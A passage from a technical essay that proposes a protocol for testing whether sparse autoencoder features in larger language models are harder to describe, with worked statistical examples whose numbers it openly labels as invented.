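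Delisle and Tan also scored the 100 latents whose removal did the most damage to each model's predictions. In Pythia 6.9B, with Qwen as the explainer, these latents averaged 0.57, compared with 0.81 for random latents. Their scores did not rise with size across the three Pythia models. The likely cause is massive activations, a few values so large that most of the variance in a layer lies along a single direction. An SAE can build that direction from many different sets of latents, and the ones it happens to use seem important without having a clear meaning. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training the SAE, the average for the most important latents rose to 0.76.

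### The protocol

A full version of the experiment could look like this:

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Subject models | At least three sizes from one family, such as Pythia 160M, 1.4B and 6.9B |
| Layers | 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each network |
| SAEs | Same design, sparsity and number of training tokens; three seeds per layer |
| Null models | A randomised copy of each subject, with its own SAEs |
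| Features | A random sample of the latents that fire often enough to test |
| Texts | Same corpora, window length, marking and random draws for every subject; both random and hard silent texts |
| Explainers | One weak, one strong |
| Judges | One weak, one strong, from different families than the explainers |
| Description budgets | 10, 30 and 100 words |
| Intruder test | A subset of the same features, without descriptions |
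| Human labels | A separate sample for each subject and each judge |
| Anchor items | Targets that are the same for every subject |

The Pythia models suit this because they share a tokeniser and training data and differ mainly in size. But they are small and old, so the result might not hold for current models. Relative depths of 25%, 50% and 75% are a common choice. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains language models to answer questions about activations, uses them for its SAEs.

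Dictionary size is harder to match across models, because neither a fixed total number of latents nor a fixed number per dimension is neutral. The experiment can use both rules in the middle layer and only one of them in the other two layers. With three model sizes, three seeds and a null model for each size, this comes to 72 SAEs. Training them would probably take most of the budget.

Explained variance is a poor check on whether the SAEs are equally good. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A better check is to remove that direction from every subject and compare how well the SAEs reconstruct the rest. Leaving out the first token of each text is enough for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, but in Pythia the direction still accounts for around 90% of the variance without that token.

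The judge should give a probability rather than a sampled yes or no. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that this removes the random part of each answer. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature instead, because that can bias the scores. Delisle and Tan used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in this way.

Researchers should also run every combination of tools with shuffled descriptions, since a stronger judge may be better at finding shortcuts in the test items. They should fix the main comparisons and decision rules before the main run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) is a good example from another field. Its method includes a null test on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and equivalence bounds, which set in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. The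 earlier method it builds on also used positive controls, which are changes known to have an effect. Here, deliberately damaged descriptions could serve as a positive control.

### Working through the crossing

From here on, numbers without a named source are invented. Suppose the experiment gives these average scores with a budget of 30 words:

| Explainer | Judge | Small model | Large model | Gap |
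|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Strong | Strong | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

Better tools shrink the gap from 0.14 to 0.04, a 71% reduction. The features and the budget stayed the same, so better descriptions of the large model's features existed, and the weak tools either didn't find them or didn't apply them properly. Of the four gaps, the explainer and judge gaps account for most of the difference between the models.

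The amount of the gap that replacing each tool closes depends on which is replaced first. Replacing the judge closes 0.04 if it is done first and 0.05 if it is done second. Replacing the explainer closes 0.05 if it is done first and 0.06 if it is done second, so both tools mattered about equally.

Scores near the top of the scale have less room to differ, so part of the shrinkage could be an artefact. Converting the scores to log-odds, ln[s/(1 − s)], tests this because it stretches the ends of the scale. On this scale, the gap still shrinks from 0.64 to 0.25 (61%), so the conclusion holds.

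Better tools raised the large model's score by 0.18 and the small model's by 0.08, so something about the large model's features made the weak tools fail more often. Greater complexity would do this if the strong explainer can find the extra conditions and fit them into 30 words. The large model's features may therefore be more complex even though the two models score nearly the same with the better tools.

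Unfamiliar subject matter could produce the same table. A latent for Romansh text is as simple as one for English text, but a weak explainer may not recognise the language. The remaining gap of 0.04 is also ambiguous, because stronger tools might close it.

The other budgets test whether description length explains the gap that remains with strong tools. If the gap closes as the budget grows, the large model's features need more words. If it stays at 0.04 and the descriptions do get longer, length isn't the problem.

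### Comparing features of equal complexity

A more direct approach is to measure the complexity of each feature independently of the disputed scores, for example by the number of parts in its semantic regex, and compare like with like. A second data set has these results:

| Complexity | Share of small model's features | Small model's score | Share of large model's features | Large model's score |
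|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 60% | 0.90 | 30% | 0.88 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.75 | 40% | 0.70 |
| Complex | 10% | 0.55 | 30% | 0.51 |
| All | 100% | 0.820 | 100% | 0.697 |

The average score is 0.123 lower in the large model than in the small one, but only 0.02 to 0.05 lower for features of equal complexity. Most of the drop occurs because a larger share of the large model's features are complex, and complex features score lower in both models.

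To divide the fall exactly, write wₖ for the share of features in group k and mₖ for their average score, with S and L for the small and large models. Then

mean(S) − mean(L) = Σₖ (wₖS − wₖL) mₖS + Σₖ wₖL (mₖS − mₖL)

The first sum is the effect of the mix, with the small model's scores held fixed:

0.30 × 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.75 − 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.085

The second is the effect of lower scores at equal complexity, using the large model's mix:

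0.30 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.038

Economists use the same method to study wage gaps and call it the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Its well-known weakness is that the answer depends on the reference group. If we weight the change in mix by the large model's scores instead, the mix accounts for 0.092 of the fall and lower scores for 0.031. The mix therefore explains 69% or 75% of the fall, depending on which model's scores we use.

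Here the choice hardly matters, but it would if the large model's complex features scored 0.31 instead of 0.51. The total fall would then be 0.183, and the mix would explain 0.085 of it (46%) at the small model's scores but 0.132 (72%) at the large model's. The results differ because the large model has both more complex features and a much lower score on them, and no formula can determine how much of the overlap to attribute to each. Reporting both versions is better than picking one or averaging them.

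The two parts also don't cleanly separate harder targets from worse tools, since complex features score low partly because the tools handle them badly. If strong tools gave scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.80 for the small model's three groups, the same change of mix would lower the average score by only 0.028 instead of 0.085. Most of the original mix effect would then have come from the tools failing on complex features. It therefore makes sense to repeat the decomposition for each combination of tools in the crossed experiment.

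Lower scores for the larger model at equal measured complexity could still be due to a real difference in complexity. Features in the "complex" group may average four conditions in the small model and five in the large one. Narrower groups reduce this problem but require more features.

### Anchor items

When two school classes sit different exams, examiners often include some questions in both. If the classes do equally well on the shared questions but one does worse overall, its exam was probably harder. Anchor items allow the same comparison here, and they are needed because the two subject models normally have no features in common.

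The simplest anchors are the rule-based features used to calibrate a pipeline, tested on the same texts for every subject model. These features don't depend on the subject model, so their scores should be the same in every arm of the experiment. If the scores differ, the pipeline has treated the arms differently, perhaps because the judge changed between runs or the windows had different lengths.

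Matched features are more informative. The experimenter runs both subject models on the same texts and looks for pairs of latents, one from each model, that fire on nearly the same tokens, for example with a correlation of at least 0.9. A shared tokeniser makes this much easier. The latents in a pair behave almost identically, so they need almost the same description, and complexity can't explain a large difference in their scores.

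Suppose the matched latents score an average of 0.86 in the small model and 0.78 in the large one, each with its own description. The explainer may have received worse examples for the large model, or the large model's SAE may fire erratically on weak activations. Scoring both latents in each pair against the same description would help distinguish these explanations. If the scores then agree, the difference came from the descriptions.

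If matched latents score the same in both models while the overall average falls, the drop must come from the unmatched latents. These may represent more complex features, but they may also be artefacts of the SAE. Matching also favours common, simple features, so similar scores on matched latents don't show that the tools work equally well on both models' complex features.

Anchors have a statistical advantage too. Miller points out that comparing two models on the same questions removes the variation that the models share. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 in each model and a correlation of 0.8 within pairs. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the difference is

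√[2 × 0.25² × (1 − 0.8) / 200] = 0.011

compared with 0.025 for two unrelated samples of 200. If the observed difference is close to zero, its 90% interval is about ±0.018, which fits within an equivalence bound of ±0.02. With unrelated samples it would be about ±0.041, and one couldn't claim that the scores were equal.

### The regression

A regression can estimate all the effects together and put intervals around them. Let L be 1 for the large model and 0 for the small one, E be 1 for the strong explainer and J be 1 for the strong judge. For each score y,

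y = β₀ + β₁L + β₂E + β₃J + β₄EJ + β₅LE + β₆LJ + β₇LEJ + u + v + e

Here u is a shift shared by all scores of the same feature, v is a shift shared by all features from the same SAE, and e is the remaining noise. The crossed table gives these coefficients:

| Term | Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | 0.74 | Small model, weak tools |
| L | −0.14 | Gap with weak tools |
| E | +0.03 | Gain from the strong explainer in the small model |
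| J | +0.04 | Gain from the strong judge in the small model |
| EJ | +0.01 | Extra gain from having both in the small model |
| LE | +0.05 | Extra gain from the strong explainer in the large model |
| LJ | +0.04 | Extra gain from the strong judge in the large model |
| LEJ | +0.01 | Further extra gain from having both in the large model |

The last three matter most here because they add up to the 0.10 by which the gap shrank. Leaving interactions out of the regression would mean assuming that better tools help both models equally, so the regression could not show that the gap was recoverable.

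To include complexity, one adds a term for each feature's complexity C and the interactions LC, EC and JC. The coefficient on L is then the gap at C = 0, so it helps to define C so that a typical feature has a value of zero. In the second data set, with simple features as the reference, the coefficient on L would be −0.02. Medium features would add −0.15 in both models and a further −0.03 in the large one. Complex features would add −0.35 in both models and a further −0.02 in the large one. Terms for the description budget and for whether the network is trained or null work the same way. The interaction between size and training is the change in the excess over the null model from the small model to the large one.

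Once C is in the model, the coefficient on L leaves out the part of size's effect that works through more complex features. A careful analysis includes estimates of the coefficient with and without C.

The terms u and v matter because the scores aren't independent. Each feature appears in all four combinations of tools, and features from one SAE share its faults. On one reading test, where many questions were about the same passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

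Each subject model has only one size, so comparing one small model with one large model can show only that those two differ, even with a million features. Attributing the difference to size requires testing more sizes, and preferably a second model family.

### How many features it takes

Miller gives a formula for the sample needed to detect a difference d in 80% of experiments at the usual 5% significance level. For two unrelated samples in which scores have a standard deviation of s, it becomes

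n = 7.85 × 2s²/d²

With s = 0.25 and d = 0.04, the gap left by the strong tools, this is about 610 features per subject. The earlier rule of two standard errors would give about half that number, but an experiment planned by that rule would miss a real difference about half the time.

But this ignores differences between SAEs. Let ρ be the share of the variance that comes from such differences, and K the number of SAEs per subject. The variance of a subject's average is then

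s² [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ/K]

Even if ρ is only 0.01, which means that the averages of different SAEs have a standard deviation of 0.025, three SAEs per subject aren't enough. The second term alone gives the difference between subjects a standard error of 0.020, and detecting a difference of 0.04 requires about 0.014. No number of features can make up for this. With nine SAEs per subject, as in the protocol, about 1,900 features are enough, or roughly 210 from each. (This treats the nine as independent, although SAEs for the same layer will resemble each other.)

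It is easier to detect that the gap shrinks. Subtracting each feature's score with weak tools from its score with strong tools removes everything about the feature that affects both scores equally. If the resulting gains have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting the 0.10 difference between the two models takes only about 60 features per subject, before allowing for differences between SAEs. Showing that the explainer mattered more than the judge (0.05 versus 0.04) would take over 6,000.

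Pilot results may not replicate in a larger sample. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), a pilot with 200 features per SAE type suggested that one type had more interpretable rare features, but the pattern disappeared with 1,000 features per type.

The scoring costs little compared with the training. *Activation Oracles* reports a cost of about $1,000 to describe and score 60,000 latents with GPT-5 mini as the judge. The experiment needs about 137,000 scores, because it tests 1,900 features from each of three subjects and their null models with every combination of two explainers, two judges and three budgets. At the same rate, these scores would cost about $2,300, although strong tools can cost many times more.

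People can't label that many descriptions. For the labelled subset and the intruder test, one can sample equal numbers of simple, medium and complex features and weight the results afterwards, because a random sample of 200 from the small model would include only about 20 complex features. The labels are used to correct each judge's scores separately for each subject.

An experiment of this size also requires many tests, so some results may look significant by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, applies it to every pairwise comparison, including those a researcher might not have reported. When Chen used Holm's method on 19 tests, three that had looked significant no longer did.

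### From results to conclusions

The rows below assume that the fall with weak tools is larger than the noise, except where they say otherwise.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Rule-based anchors score lower in the large model's arm | The pipeline treated the two arms differently; fix it before going on |
| Matched features score lower in the large model | At least part of the fall isn't due to complexity |
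| The null models' scores fall by as much as the trained models' | The cause is something they share, such as the dictionary or layer width |
| The gap shrinks a lot with a better judge alone | The old judge caused much of it |
| The gap shrinks a lot with a better explainer alone | The old explainer caused much of it |
| The gap shrinks only when both improve | Both tools were too weak, and testing one at a time would have hidden this |
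| The gap grows with better tools | The weak tools were hiding a difference between the models |
| With strong tools, the gap closes only at larger budgets, and intruder scores are equal | The large model's features take more words to describe |
| The gap survives strong tools and large budgets, intruder scores also fall, and independent measures show higher complexity | Harder targets are the best explanation, though a better description could still turn up |
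| The gap survives strong tools and large budgets, but intruder scores and measured complexity are the same | Cannot tell: the tools may still be too weak, or the measures may miss the relevant kind of complexity |
| The direction of the trend depends on how one matches dictionary size | Cannot tell: the effect of size is mixed up with the effect of the dictionary |
| The interval for the gap includes both zero and differences that would matter | Cannot tell: the experiment needs more SAEs or more features |

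Several rows can apply at once. Often, the gap would probably shrink with better tools and also depend on the mix of features. In that case, the result is the amount each cause contributes to the gap.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for papers that use these scores, covering the corpus, how the examples were sampled, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. For a comparison between model sizes, a report should also include:

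- the number of SAEs, layers and seeds for each subject, and how the dictionary sizes were matched
- how many latents dropped out because they fired too rarely
- the score for every combination of explainer, judge and budget, with the actual length of the descriptions
- the same scores for null models, shuffled descriptions, anchor items and the best description-free rule
- the judge's error rates on human labels, separately for each subject
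- the share of features at each level of complexity, and both versions of the decomposition
- intervals that allow for groups of related scores, and which comparisons the researchers planned in advance
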